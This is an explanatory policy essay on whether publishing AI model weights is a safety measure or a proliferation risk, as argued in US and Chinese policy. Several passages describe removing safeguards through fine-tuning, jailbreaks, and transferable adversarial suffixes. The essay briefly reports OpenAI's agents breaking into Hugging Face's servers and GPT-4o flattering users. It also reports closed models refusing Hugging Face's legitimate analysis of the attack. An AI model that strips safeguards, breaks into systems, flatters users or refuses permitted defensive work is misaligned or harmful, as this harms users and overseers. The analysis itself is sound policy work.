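# Open-source AI as a safety measure or a safety risk in US and Chinese policy

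## What open weights are and what the dispute is about

American and Chinese officials mostly use "open-source AI" to mean AI models that anyone may download. A developer trains a model and publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, on a public website. Other people can then run the model on their own machines and change it as they like. Chinese officials promote such releases as a way to include poorer countries and to free users from dependence on a few foreign suppliers. Much Western work on catastrophic risk treats the release of a powerful model as proliferation, a term from nuclear policy for the spread of a dangerous capability to actors who lacked it. The dispute is over whether publishing weights makes people safer; hardly anyone disagrees about the technical effects.

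### What publication changes

A language model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, and its weights determine what that output is. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, describes weights in its report on open models as numerical values that a model learns from numerous examples during training. Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion of these values, or parameters, according to its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, puts the download at 1.56 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a multinational review of the evidence on AI risks, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and a developer that publishes the weights gives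 away what that money produced.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own computers and sells access through an app or a programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive answers. Because every request passes through computers the developer controls, it can identify customers, block some requests, keep records, ban accounts and quickly replace the model. Some companies take an intermediate approach. Some let customers adjust a model through the API without giving them the weights, and some show the weights to vetted researchers before anyone else.

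Once the weights are public, the developer has none of these powers over other people's copies. Altering a copy also costs little compared with training a model from scratch. The usual method is fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on new data. NTIA gives the example of adding text from a language or culture that the original training data left out. Users can also shrink a model so that it runs on smaller machines, or merge several models into one.

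Open weights also let users remove a model's safeguards (the refusal training, filters and monitoring meant to stop it from helping with harm). Filters and monitoring are separate from the weights, so a user who runs the model on their own hardware can leave them out. Refusal training changes the weights themselves, but fine-tuning can undo it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data will strip the safeguards from any model, so developers can at most make this onerous. They report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models for this purpose. Users also find prompts ("jailbreaks") that get around a closed model's safeguards, but its developer can notice a jailbreak and patch it for everyone.

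The difference is clearest when a model proves flawed after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its closed models, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, which the company cannot roll back for its users. OpenAI could publish a corrected version but could not make anyone install it, and products that other firms had built on the original would keep its flaws.

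Hosting sites such as Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, can delete a model's page. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this as a real barrier to casual misuse, though it does little against a determined person if somebody else kept a copy. Some developers do not use a central host. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7b model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol in which users pass pieces of a file directly to each other, so there is no single server for a court to shut down.

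Not everyone can run every open model. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that the most capable ones can need millions of dollars in hardware to run at full capacity. Few people own such hardware, so most users of these models will rent space in a commercial data centre, where, as NTIA observes, legal demands are easier to enforce. A government therefore has some control over users of the largest models, through the firms that rent out the machines, but almost none over someone running a small model on a laptop.

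### Open weights and open source

Software developers define open source more strictly than most officials do. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, has also published one for AI. It requires developers to release the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The terms must let anyone use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. Developers need not release data they have no right to share, but they must describe it. People still disagree about which components a developer must publish and whether any restrictions on use are acceptable.

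Olmo 3 is open source in the strict sense. Its maker, the American non-profit institute Ai2 (2025), published the weights and the whole training dataset of 5.9 trillion tokens (words and fragments of words). The release post, Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, also lists the code, the training logs and snapshots from the middle of training. The largest version has 32 billion parameters, about one-ninetieth as many as Kimi K3.

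Kimi K3 has open weights, but at its launch in July 2026 Moonshot had not disclosed the training datasets or methods, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. Anyone with enough hardware can run and change the model, but they cannot rebuild it or check what data it was trained on. Many other well-known models are in the same position. Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025), a network for open-source offices in organisations, list Meta's Llama and Mistral's Mixtral among those that fail the Open Source Initiative's test.

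Officials use the term "open source" more loosely. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) applied it to Kimi K3 on 18 July, when Moonshot had released neither the training data nor the weights, which came out nine days later. Readers of policy documents from either country are usually safest taking "open source" to mean "open weights" unless the text shows otherwise. The distinction matters less to the safety dispute than one might expect, because a person who wants to misuse a model, or a ministry that wants to run one without asking a foreign company, needs the weights but not the training data. The data matter more to someone deciding whether to trust the model.

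### One set of facts, two judgements

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, an American developer of closed models, to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the country, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic disputed the grounds, which concerned a possible jailbreak, and said it was working to restore access.

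A Kenyan health ministry that had built a service on Fable 5 would be right to say that a foreign government had switched off part of its work without notice, for reasons that had nothing to do with Kenya. If the ministry had been running an open-weight model on its own servers, a letter to the developer would not have interrupted the service. But if the jailbreak had been as serious as the government feared, an official responsible for preventing cyberattacks would also be right to say that a dangerous model had been taken out of service within about a day. That would have been impossible with an open-weight model.

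People who run a model on their own computers also don't have to send their data to its developer, which keeps a hospital's patient records private but can also keep evidence of a crime from the developer. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how Anthropic caught and banned users whose work with its Claude models could have supported biological weapons development. Anthropic could do this partly because the models ran on a system it oversaw. But the article also describes a case in which open-weight models helped the victim of an attack. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, closed models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack because their safeguards misclassified the analysis as an attack, so Hugging Face used open-weight models instead.

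Neither judgement follows neatly from the facts. A downloaded model protects its user from a cut-off, but the user still depends on the developer for better versions and usually on foreign suppliers for the chips to run it. The user also inherits whatever the developer trained into the model. Webster notes that Chinese models carry some political discipline in their weights, which the Kenyan ministry would get too. The ministry could try to train it out, but would first have to identify it.

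The case against release depends heavily on what the model can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that for models too weak to be dangerous, the benefits of openness may well outweigh the added risk. These benefits include adaptation to minority languages and participation by communities that would otherwise have no part in AI development. The question is harder for frontier models, which are at or near the highest capability of their time, and for the open-weight models close behind them. The report estimated in February 2026 that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones. If that holds, a developer's control over who uses a new capability lasts for months, until a downloadable model offers something similar.

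### Marginal risk

Much of the argument over particular releases is about marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, older open models and other tools such as search engines. Marginal risk can be much smaller than the total harm people do with the model, because some of that harm would have happened without the release.

In a hypothetical case, 10 of 1,000 would-be attackers succeed each year without a new model. After its release, 12 succeed, 8 of them using the model, but 6 of those 8 would have succeeded without it. The marginal risk is 2 successful attacks a year, even though 8 involved the model.

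The comparison keeps people from blaming open models for harm that a search engine would have allowed anyway, but it can also hide the combined effect of many releases. If four more developers each publish a model that adds another 2 attacks, the yearly total reaches 20, double the original number, yet each of the five developers can truthfully say that its own release made only a small difference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns about this accumulation. NTIA, which bases its whole analysis on marginal risk, adds that having one unsafe open model already available is no reason to publish a second.

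Researchers mostly study models that have already been released, so the evidence that would justify holding a model back may arrive only after its release. The developer can still withdraw a closed model at that point, but it can't recall open weights that others have downloaded.

### What *anquan* means

The term "safety" is also difficult, because Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translates Chinese policy documents, noted in its translation of a draft Chinese AI law that the translator had to choose between the two English words case by case. The bilingual edition of the Chinese government's white paper on national security (Foreign Languages Press, 2025) translates *guojia anquan* as "national security", but when *anquan* follows the Chinese term for "artificial intelligence", the usual English translation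 is "AI safety".

An English reader may then misunderstand *anquan*. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, and some Western researchers took it as a sign that developers in both countries now feared the same catastrophes. *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), by China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, compares the pledge with standards that China's internet regulator issued a few months later. Ten of the 17 companies had helped to write those standards. They list 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", which include undermining national unity and endangering national security. The standards also require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month.

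This is good evidence that *anquan* includes control of information, but weaker evidence that it excludes everything else, because the standards govern chatbots for the Chinese public, where censorship is likely to be a major concern. CSET notes that another Chinese standard for generative AI lists algorithmic bias, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement among its risks, and also sets rules for answering questions about Chinese history. Webster thinks that the Chinese leadership's calls to keep AI under control would also cover the disasters that Western safety researchers fear. A Chinese text on "AI safety" may therefore be about engineered viruses, national security, or what a chatbot tells people about Taiwan, and readers can only tell by checking which risks it names.

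### The question

Published weights cross borders as easily as any other file. For that reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls managing their misuse a shared international interest. Even with that shared interest, states that disagree about whether release is protective or dangerous may not accept a common rule on it.

Such a rule would have to apply before publication, because published weights cannot be recalled. Someone would have to judge each model while its developer still held the only copy, and a country that relies on foreign open models for its independence would have to let that reviewer decide which ones it could have. Governments might also find it easier to agree on the wording of the rule than on what to test. Two governments could both agree to a "safety review" before release, and then one could test for help with pathogens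 and the other for answers about Taiwan.

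## The Western case that releasing weights is proliferation, 2019 to January 2025

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs, but held back the full version. It published the smallest of four sizes, with 124 million parameters, and released the larger ones over the next nine months, ending with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. OpenAI explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that it worried about people using the model to write fake news, impersonate others by email or flood social media with abuse. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the delay as a way to give researchers time to test for bias and everyone else time to prepare for misuse.

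Very little misuse turned up, and OpenAI gave that as one of its reasons for publishing the two largest versions. People who had thought the caution overblown could cite this result, but a staged release also lets the developer watch what people do with a small model and stop before publishing a bigger one. The developer loses that option if the weights leak early. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before releasing the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that the weights leaked 12 days later.

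Meta had the same trouble with its language model LLaMA in early 2023. It gave the weights to researchers who applied for them and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, somebody leaked them. Two US senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, wrote to Meta's chief executive with concerns about how the company had released the model, as Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues recount in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). A single careless or dishonest recipient can make weights public even when a company shares them only with a vetted group.

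### The argument from proliferation

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) turned worries like these into a full argument in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model that people adapt to many tasks.) They accept that open source has done more good than harm for most software and most AI so far, but conclude that developers should not publish some future models, at least at first. Their argument has four premises: these models will be dangerously capable, users can remove the safeguards, nobody can recall the weights, and publication gives many more people access to the models.

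Seger and colleagues use "dangerous capability" to mean something severe, such as help with making a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. One definition they cite sets the bar at tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They concede that the models of 2023 had arguably not reached it, but point to evidence that such abilities were starting to appear. Anthropic, for example, had reported that a model without safeguards could speed up misuse of biology compared with internet access alone. It thought the effect was probably small then but could become real within two or three years. This premise was therefore a forecast, and Seger and colleagues advise developers to assume that the next generation of models might have dangerous capabilities.

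There was already firm evidence that users could remove the safeguards on open models. Anyone could switch off Stable Diffusion's content filter by deleting one line of code. Fine-tuning could undo refusal training. It could also restore abilities that the developer had removed before release, although this required suitable data and more skill. Open weights could also help users get around the safeguards on closed models. Researchers used two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, to compute strings of characters that made a model comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it. The same strings worked on the closed models GPT-4, Bard and Claude.

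Seger and colleagues add that users' incentives make a released model harder to recall. People install ordinary software updates partly to protect themselves, but a safety update to a model often protects other people by removing something the model could do, so a user who wants that ability has a reason to keep the old version.

The cost of running a published model limits how many people could use it. Seger and colleagues estimate that the largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, while anyone could rent the two chips needed to run it for about $4 an hour. Running a model for millions of users is expensive, but some attacks might need only a few answers from it. Someone trying to disrupt a power station, for example, may need to find only one serious flaw in its software.

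Publication also helps defenders, so these premises don't settle the matter. With ordinary software, it usually helps defenders more than attackers, because attackers can often find the bugs anyway, and a single patch tends to fix a bug completely and reach users through automatic updates. A flaw in a model, by contrast, may come from its training data in ways that nobody understands, and fixes are often partial. Sometimes the remedy lies outside the model, such as stricter checks on who may buy dangerous materials. Seger and colleagues draw on Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe's study of when publishing research favours attack over defence, and tentatively conclude that publishing a highly capable model favours attackers more than publishing software does.

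They also think developers could provide some of the benefits of openness by other means, such as special API access for researchers, weights for vetted partners, and citizens' assemblies with a say in what companies do. These measures would help an outside auditor a good deal but do less for a government that wants a model nobody can take away from it.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

The word "proliferation" suggests that weights resemble nuclear material. The two are most alike in how they are produced. A bomb programme needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which only large, expensive plants can make, and a frontier model needs large, expensive data centres. Seger and colleagues put the computing cost of training a frontier model in 2023 at $10 million to $100 million and cite a projection of $1 billion to $10 billion in the following years. Few organisations can spend that much,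 so a government can find and regulate them.

The comparison with nuclear proliferation weakens once a model exists, because anyone who has the weights can copy them without using them up. A country that gives away a kilogram of uranium has a kilogram less, and inspectors can weigh what is left and check it against the records. Seger and colleagues note that in 2023 model files were usually smaller than 256 gigabytes and that people could share them without leaving a trace. South Africa also let inspectors verify that it had dismantled its nuclear weapons around 1990, but nobody could verify that every holder of a model had deleted it. In this respect weights are more like the blueprint of a weapon than the weapon itself. This strengthens the case for preventing a dangerous release, and it means that nuclear-style controls would achieve little afterwards.

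Withholding a model also delays others less than withholding uranium does, because the cost of training an equally powerful model falls much faster than the cost of enriching uranium. Seger and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-3, the most powerful language model of mid-2020, cost at least $4.6 million. By September 2022, better chips and more efficient methods meant that a developer could in theory have trained an equally powerful model for $450,000.

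Bomb-grade uranium and model weights differ most in how far they take the recipient toward a weapon. Someone with enough uranium has overcome the hardest obstacle to building a bomb, while someone who gets biological advice from a model still has to obtain materials and do skilled laboratory work. Defenders can also use the same model to find and repair flaws in their own systems, but owning uranium does not protect a city from bombs. How well the comparison fits a particular model therefore depends on how much the model adds to what an attacker already has.

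### The marginal-risk reply

Kapoor and colleagues tried to make that something researchers could check. The paper has 25 authors. Most worked at universities and non-profits, but some worked for organisations with a stake in open models, including Meta and Hugging Face. Their main complaint was about evidence. Language models could produce accurate information about dangerous viruses, but so could a search engine. Two studies from early 2024 found that the models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet.

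They listed six steps that a complete study of misuse should contain, based on how computer security specialists analyse threats. They then graded seven earlier studies, one for each kind of misuse. The table gives the steps and what they found in one of the seven, a 2023 study by Gopal and others on whether publishing the weights of future models would give many people access to pandemic viruses.

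| Step | What the analyst should establish | What Kapoor and colleagues found in the virus study |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources | Clear: untrained people obtain and make pandemic viruses |
| 2. Existing risk | How great the danger is without open models | No account of how such a person could succeed without a model |
| 3. Existing defences | Which laws and tools already protect people, and how well | Brief, with nothing on controls over raw materials or DNA-making machines |
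| 4. Marginal risk | What open models add, compared with existing tools or closed models | No comparison with the internet, or with jailbroken closed models |
| 5. Ease of defence | Whether new defences could deal with the added risk | Proposes legal liability and insurance, without evidence that they would work |
| 6. Uncertainty | Which assumptions the result depends on | No analysis of them, for example of how models would improve |

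Six of the seven studies were incomplete; the exception dealt with AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. One of the six, Seger and colleagues' discussion of cyberattacks, described malware in broad terms, did not identify the likely attackers, and offered no evidence that open models had contributed to any incident. Kapoor and colleagues say that a study with a gap may still be right, but it cannot, by itself, show that open models increase the danger to society.

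Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two cases, with opposite results. The first was using AI to find software flaws automatically. Attackers already had tools for this, such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until it fails. The researchers knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully used open models for this purpose. Closed models offered limited protection, because a request to find a flaw may come from someone who intends to fix it. When the researchers showed the same faulty code to ChatGPT and to the open model Llama 2, both spotted the problem. They judged the marginal risk from the models of early 2024 to be low, assuming that defenders would continue to have better tools than attackers and that more capable models would not greatly change the balance.

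The other case was sexual imagery of real people, made without their consent. Such images existed long before open image models, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had used older methods to produce more than 100,000 of them. But users could fine-tune open models to depict a particular person, and people with no technical skill could then use the result. There were already victims, and Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk and few good defences. They thought it was generally too late for non-proliferation because many of the models could run on a phone. They recommended acting against models tailored for this purpose and against the distribution of the images.

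The framework has limits, most of which its authors point out. It does not weigh risks against benefits, so it isn't enough to decide whether a developer should release a model. It covers only dangers that people have already identified, and the paper leaves aside scenarios in which an AI system takes control from people. Researchers have also been slow to apply it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still do not systematically compare open models with closed models and existing tools.

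The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Seger and colleagues agreed that the models of 2023 were probably not dangerous enough to withhold, and Kapoor and colleagues agreed that marginal risk could grow as models improved. They disagreed about the burden of proof. Kapoor and colleagues wanted evidence of added harm before governments restricted anything. That rule is sensible for scams, where society can learn from the first cases and respond, but poor for pandemics, where the first one could be catastrophic. Nobody can produce evidence about a model that does not exist yet, but a regulator who needs no evidence could justify withholding almost anything.

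### US policy before 2025

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, adopted part of the proliferation argument. It required developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. They also had to report safety test results and the measures they took to protect the weights from theft. The main threshold was far above the compute used to train the open models of the day. Training the largest Llama 2 model would have taken only about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fiftieth of the threshold, even if Meta's chips had run at full speed throughout.

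The order counted a model as potentially dangerous even if the developer had added safeguards, which fits the premise that users can remove them. It required the Commerce Department to consult the public about open weights and report to the president, but it did not ban publishing weights. NTIA, the department's telecommunications agency, opened the consultation in February 2024.

NTIA mostly sided with the reply in the resulting report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), published on 30 July. According to Akin's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), NTIA concluded from its marginal-risk analysis that the government should not restrict the publication of weights for the time being, but it did not claim to have shown that open models were safe. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in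 report to White House* (2024) reports that NTIA called marginal risks and benefits extremely difficult to quantify and said it could offer little insight into future models. It therefore wanted the government to gather better evidence first.

NTIA planned to collect evidence, evaluate it, and act if the results called for it. According to the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the evaluation would involve measuring how long open models took to match the abilities of the leading closed ones, developing benchmarks that could trigger action, and keeping enough experts in government to interpret the results. If a dangerous ability appears in a closed model first, the lag gives officials time to study it and prepare before open models catch up. The actions NTIA left open for later included restrictions on access.

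California's legislature tried to go further in August 2024, when it passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and more than $100 million to train. A developer would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and withhold the model if it posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. The bill did not ban open weights, and the duty to shut down a model covered only copies that the developer controlled. But the developer would also have had to consider what other people might do with altered copies. An altered copy would have become someone else's responsibility only if that person had spent more than $10 million retraining it.

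In February 2024, before the legislature voted, Kapoor and colleagues had warned that developers of open models would find this kind of duty to prevent downstream misuse very hard, if not impossible, to meet. A supporter of the bill could reply that developers have more reason to test a model before publication if they will lose control of it afterwards. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting mainly that it singled out the largest and most expensive models and could miss smaller, specialised ones that were just as dangerous. Seger and colleagues had raised a similar concern, citing research showing that ordinary drug-discovery software could help design chemical weapons.

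### The AI Diffusion Rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Much of it dealt with chips, but it also included the first US export controls on AI models, according to Simpson Thacher & Bartlett's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025). A company would need a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP or more, and BIS would normally refuse one for destinations outside a group of allied countries. The rule also covered models trained abroad on chips subject to US controls, so a Chinese company could have needed American permission to transfer its own model to another company in China.

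Published weights were exempt, so an American developer would have needed a licence to send a powerful model's weights to one Kenyan firm, but not to post them online for anyone to download. By the proliferation argument this is backwards, because posting the weights spreads them further.

One reason for the exemption was that US export law had long excluded published information. Another was that a licensing system doesn't suit a release with no particular recipient. Just Security, a website on national security law, points out that controls on open models would force developers to check who their users were, which would end open access. BIS also judged, much as NTIA had, that the benefits of letting developers publish weights outweighed the dangers for the time being.

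Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* describes a further exemption that also reflects marginal-risk reasoning. Closed models less powerful than the best published model needed no licence either. If someone had published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, companies could have freely exported closed models trained with 2 × 10²⁶, because a foreign buyer could already download something better. Each record-setting open release would therefore have loosened the controls on closed models too. The rule's weakness was that it measured a model's power only by training compute, so a closed model built with better methods could have escaped control even if it was more capable than an open model that had used more compute.

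None of this had any practical effect on weights at first. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not believe that any existing model met the conditions for control, and it gave companies 120 days, until 15 May 2025, before most of the rule bound them. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office. On 13 May his administration announced that it would also rescind the Diffusion Rule and told officials not to enforce it, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports. BIS did not formally rescind the rule until 19 November 2026, in a new rule about foreign companies' remote access to chips. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that this also removed the control on model weights.

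## The Chinese case for open source, 2017 to 2025

While American officials argued about whether to restrict model weights, Chinese officials wrote support for open source into successive national plans. They and their advisers gave three reasons: it would let poorer countries take part in AI, it would protect users if a foreign supplier cut them off, and outsiders could make models safer by inspecting them. The companies that published the weights had their own commercial reasons.

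### Open source in official plans

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT. The plan's goal was to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. One of its four basic principles is "Open-Source and Open", as translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). There the State Council promised to "advocate the concept of open-source sharing" among companies, universities and researchers, and to have military and civilian researchers share their results. That section does not mention poorer countries. The State Council admitted that China lagged behind developed countries in core algorithms and high-end chips, and openness was one way to catch up.

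By October 2023 Chinese officials were presenting openness to the rest of the world as a matter of fairness. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) said that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, and urged them to "make AI technologies available to the public under open-source terms". The same paragraph opposed technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", the ministry's usual term for American sanctions and export controls. *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative, offering an open approach* (2023), in the state newspaper Global Times, was blunter and contrasted the initiative with a "US blockade". ChinaTalk's *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance* described the timing as awkward because China's internet regulator had recently banned Hugging Face.

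On 26 July 2025, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which called for cross-border open-source communities and for governments to "enable the open flow of non-sensitive technology resources". A month later the State Council released its "AI Plus" plan, *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025), to spread AI through the whole Chinese economy. The plan promised to "push for AI technologies to be open-source and accessible" and to help the Global South build up its abilities. It also encouraged universities to give students course credit for open-source work and to count such work as an achievement for staff. A later plan for manufacturing, translated by CSET as *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, repeats the phrase from 2017 in its goal of a world-leading "open-source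 and open" ecosystem.

These promises require less than they seem to. The Foreign Ministry did not mention model weights in either of its texts, and in 2025 it gave technical documentation and instructions for using APIs as examples of what developers should share. The word "non-sensitive" also leaves each government free to decide what is too sensitive to share. No country could use these documents to demand a particular Chinese model.

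### Including poorer countries

The argument from inclusion is that a government without hundreds of millions of dollars to train its own model can download one and adapt it to local languages and needs. China Daily (2025), a state newspaper, supported the Action Plan on these grounds, saying that shared open-source projects would lower technical barriers and give developing countries a workable way to take part in AI innovation.

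Part of the Chinese case is clearly right. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford review of Chinese open-weight models, describes Alibaba's Qwen3 family, which covers 119 languages and ranges from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters. A model with around 1 billion parameters can run on a smartphone without a connection to a data centre. Chinese models are also cheap to use through an API. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for a US congressional commission on China, compares two models that had the same score on a combined index of benchmarks in January 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost about $1.20 per million tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81.

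There is less evidence about who benefits. In September 2025, Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, and 63% of the new fine-tuned or otherwise altered models on the site that month were based on Chinese models. But downloads do not show whether anyone used a model, and nobody can count the copies on private machines. Several of the best-documented users are rich, including Singapore's national AI programme, which built its main language model on Qwen, and Airbnb, which uses Qwen for customer service. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) says that uptake in Africa and Latin America has been quick but gives no figures.

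It would also be fair to hold the benefits to the standard that Kapoor and colleagues set for the risks, and ask what Chinese releases add to what people could already get. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models and vote for the better one, Chinese labs had 22 open models ahead of the best American one in early December 2025. The top Chinese model, GLM-4.6, led OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b by 74 points, which on that scale means voters would prefer it about 60% of the time. But France's Mistral Large 3 was only 13 points behind GLM-4.6, close to an even match. So Chinese labs gave users many more strong models to choose from, but by then somebody who wanted one without a Chinese developer could find it. (Meinhardt and colleagues warn that developers can game such rankings.)

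Inclusion also depends on hardware. A senior engineer at Zhipu, the Beijing company also known as Z.ai, told Cheung and Wang that publishing the most advanced weights changes little, because most people lack the computing power to run them at a scale that would threaten China's security. If so, most health ministries in poor countries lack that computing power too. They could use smaller models or rent computers, possibly from a Chinese company. Huawei, for example, markets DeepSeek's models as part of its cloud service in South Africa and elsewhere in sub-Saharan Africa.

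Some Chinese scholars see foreign use of Chinese open models as an advantage for China. Cheung and Wang quote the law professor Zhang Huibin, who argues that countries using these models will "naturally accept" the technical standards and norms that come with them. The models are no less useful to a clinic or a school for this reason, but they bring some Chinese influence, which recipients should consider when deciding whether to use them.

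### Protection from a cut-off

Chinese advisers worried about foreign suppliers years before Chinese companies had models that others wanted. The newsletter chinapolicy cites a 2019 article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's leading journal, which warned that Meta and Google had built PyTorch and TensorFlow, the main software frameworks for training AI models. In 2021 Wang Xiaodong, an official at a state information centre, said that sanctions could cut Chinese developers off from updates overnight, because GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, belongs to Microsoft and is subject to US law.

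PyTorch and TensorFlow are both open source, but that had not reassured the advisers. If Chinese developers lost access, they could keep using the versions they had but would miss later improvements. The government therefore supported domestic backups, which remain much smaller than the originals. Gitee, a Chinese equivalent of GitHub, has about 14 million users to GitHub's 150 million. ModelScope, the equivalent of Hugging Face, holds about 170,000 models to Hugging Face's more than 2 million. A Kenyan ministry that runs Qwen could likewise keep its current version but would miss later improvements if Kenya fell out with Beijing.

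Chinese developers knew from experience how much a downloaded model can help. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China, and a month later ChatGPT showed how far ahead American labs were. As Meinhardt and colleagues recount, many Chinese labs then built their first models on Meta's Llama. The weights were public, so the US government could not take them back. Americans who worry about proliferation could see this as a warning, since an American release had helped a rival catch up.

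Zhang Huibin and a co-author published a more exact version of the argument in June 2026, according to Cheung and Wang. They argue that a government relying on a foreign closed model sends its data abroad, cannot inspect the system, and can lose the service if the owner stops it. Switching to a domestic closed model fixes the first two problems, but the owner can still stop the service. Only a user who holds the weights avoids all three. Chinese officials seem to have found this persuasive for their own work. By one count from March 2025, at least 72 local government agencies had installed adapted versions of DeepSeek's models.

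Publishing a model's weights can also protect its supplier. The AI Diffusion Rule's exemption for published weights would have covered Chinese models too. Zhang and his co-author point out that American law lets published Chinese models spread around the world.

Downloading a model reduces a user's dependence on suppliers only for the model itself. If a ministry runs Qwen on rented Huawei servers and Huawei's engineers maintain the service, Huawei can still switch it off. Meinhardt and colleagues judge dependence by how many layers of a service, such as the model, servers and maintenance, come from one supplier. They also noted in December 2025 that Beijing could restrict future open releases after a serious accident or a threat to national security, although they saw no sign that this was imminent.

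### Safety through inspection

The best-known public debate over whether openness makes AI safer took place in Paris in February 2025, at a forum alongside an international AI summit. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua University in Beijing, shared a panel with Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who leads the *International AI Safety Report*. According to the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*, Fu thanked Bengio for the "very, very long" report but had not finished the Chinese translation, which ran to about 400 pages.

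She then argued that building on open source was the most effective way to keep AI from causing harm, because people have "better opportunities to detect and solve problems". She said the secrecy of the big American companies made people nervous. Bengio disagreed, because criminals could misuse open models. But he conceded that it was easier to spot safety problems in the Chinese company DeepSeek's assistant than in ChatGPT.

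Tsinghua CISS, at Fu's own university, published an account of the panel, *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), which matches the BBC's report of what she and Bengio argued. In it, she defended open source "despite its risks" and presented that as the view of Chinese academics and companies. Fu accepted that open models carry risks and Bengio accepted that they are easier to examine, but they disagreed about which mattered more.

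Fu makes a strong case that open source helps people detect problems. Although a model's weights can't be read like source code, anyone who has them can run as many tests as they like, examine the model's inner workings and publish the results without the developer's permission. Outsiders did this with DeepSeek's models, and some, including US government testers, found that the models' safeguards were easy to get around.

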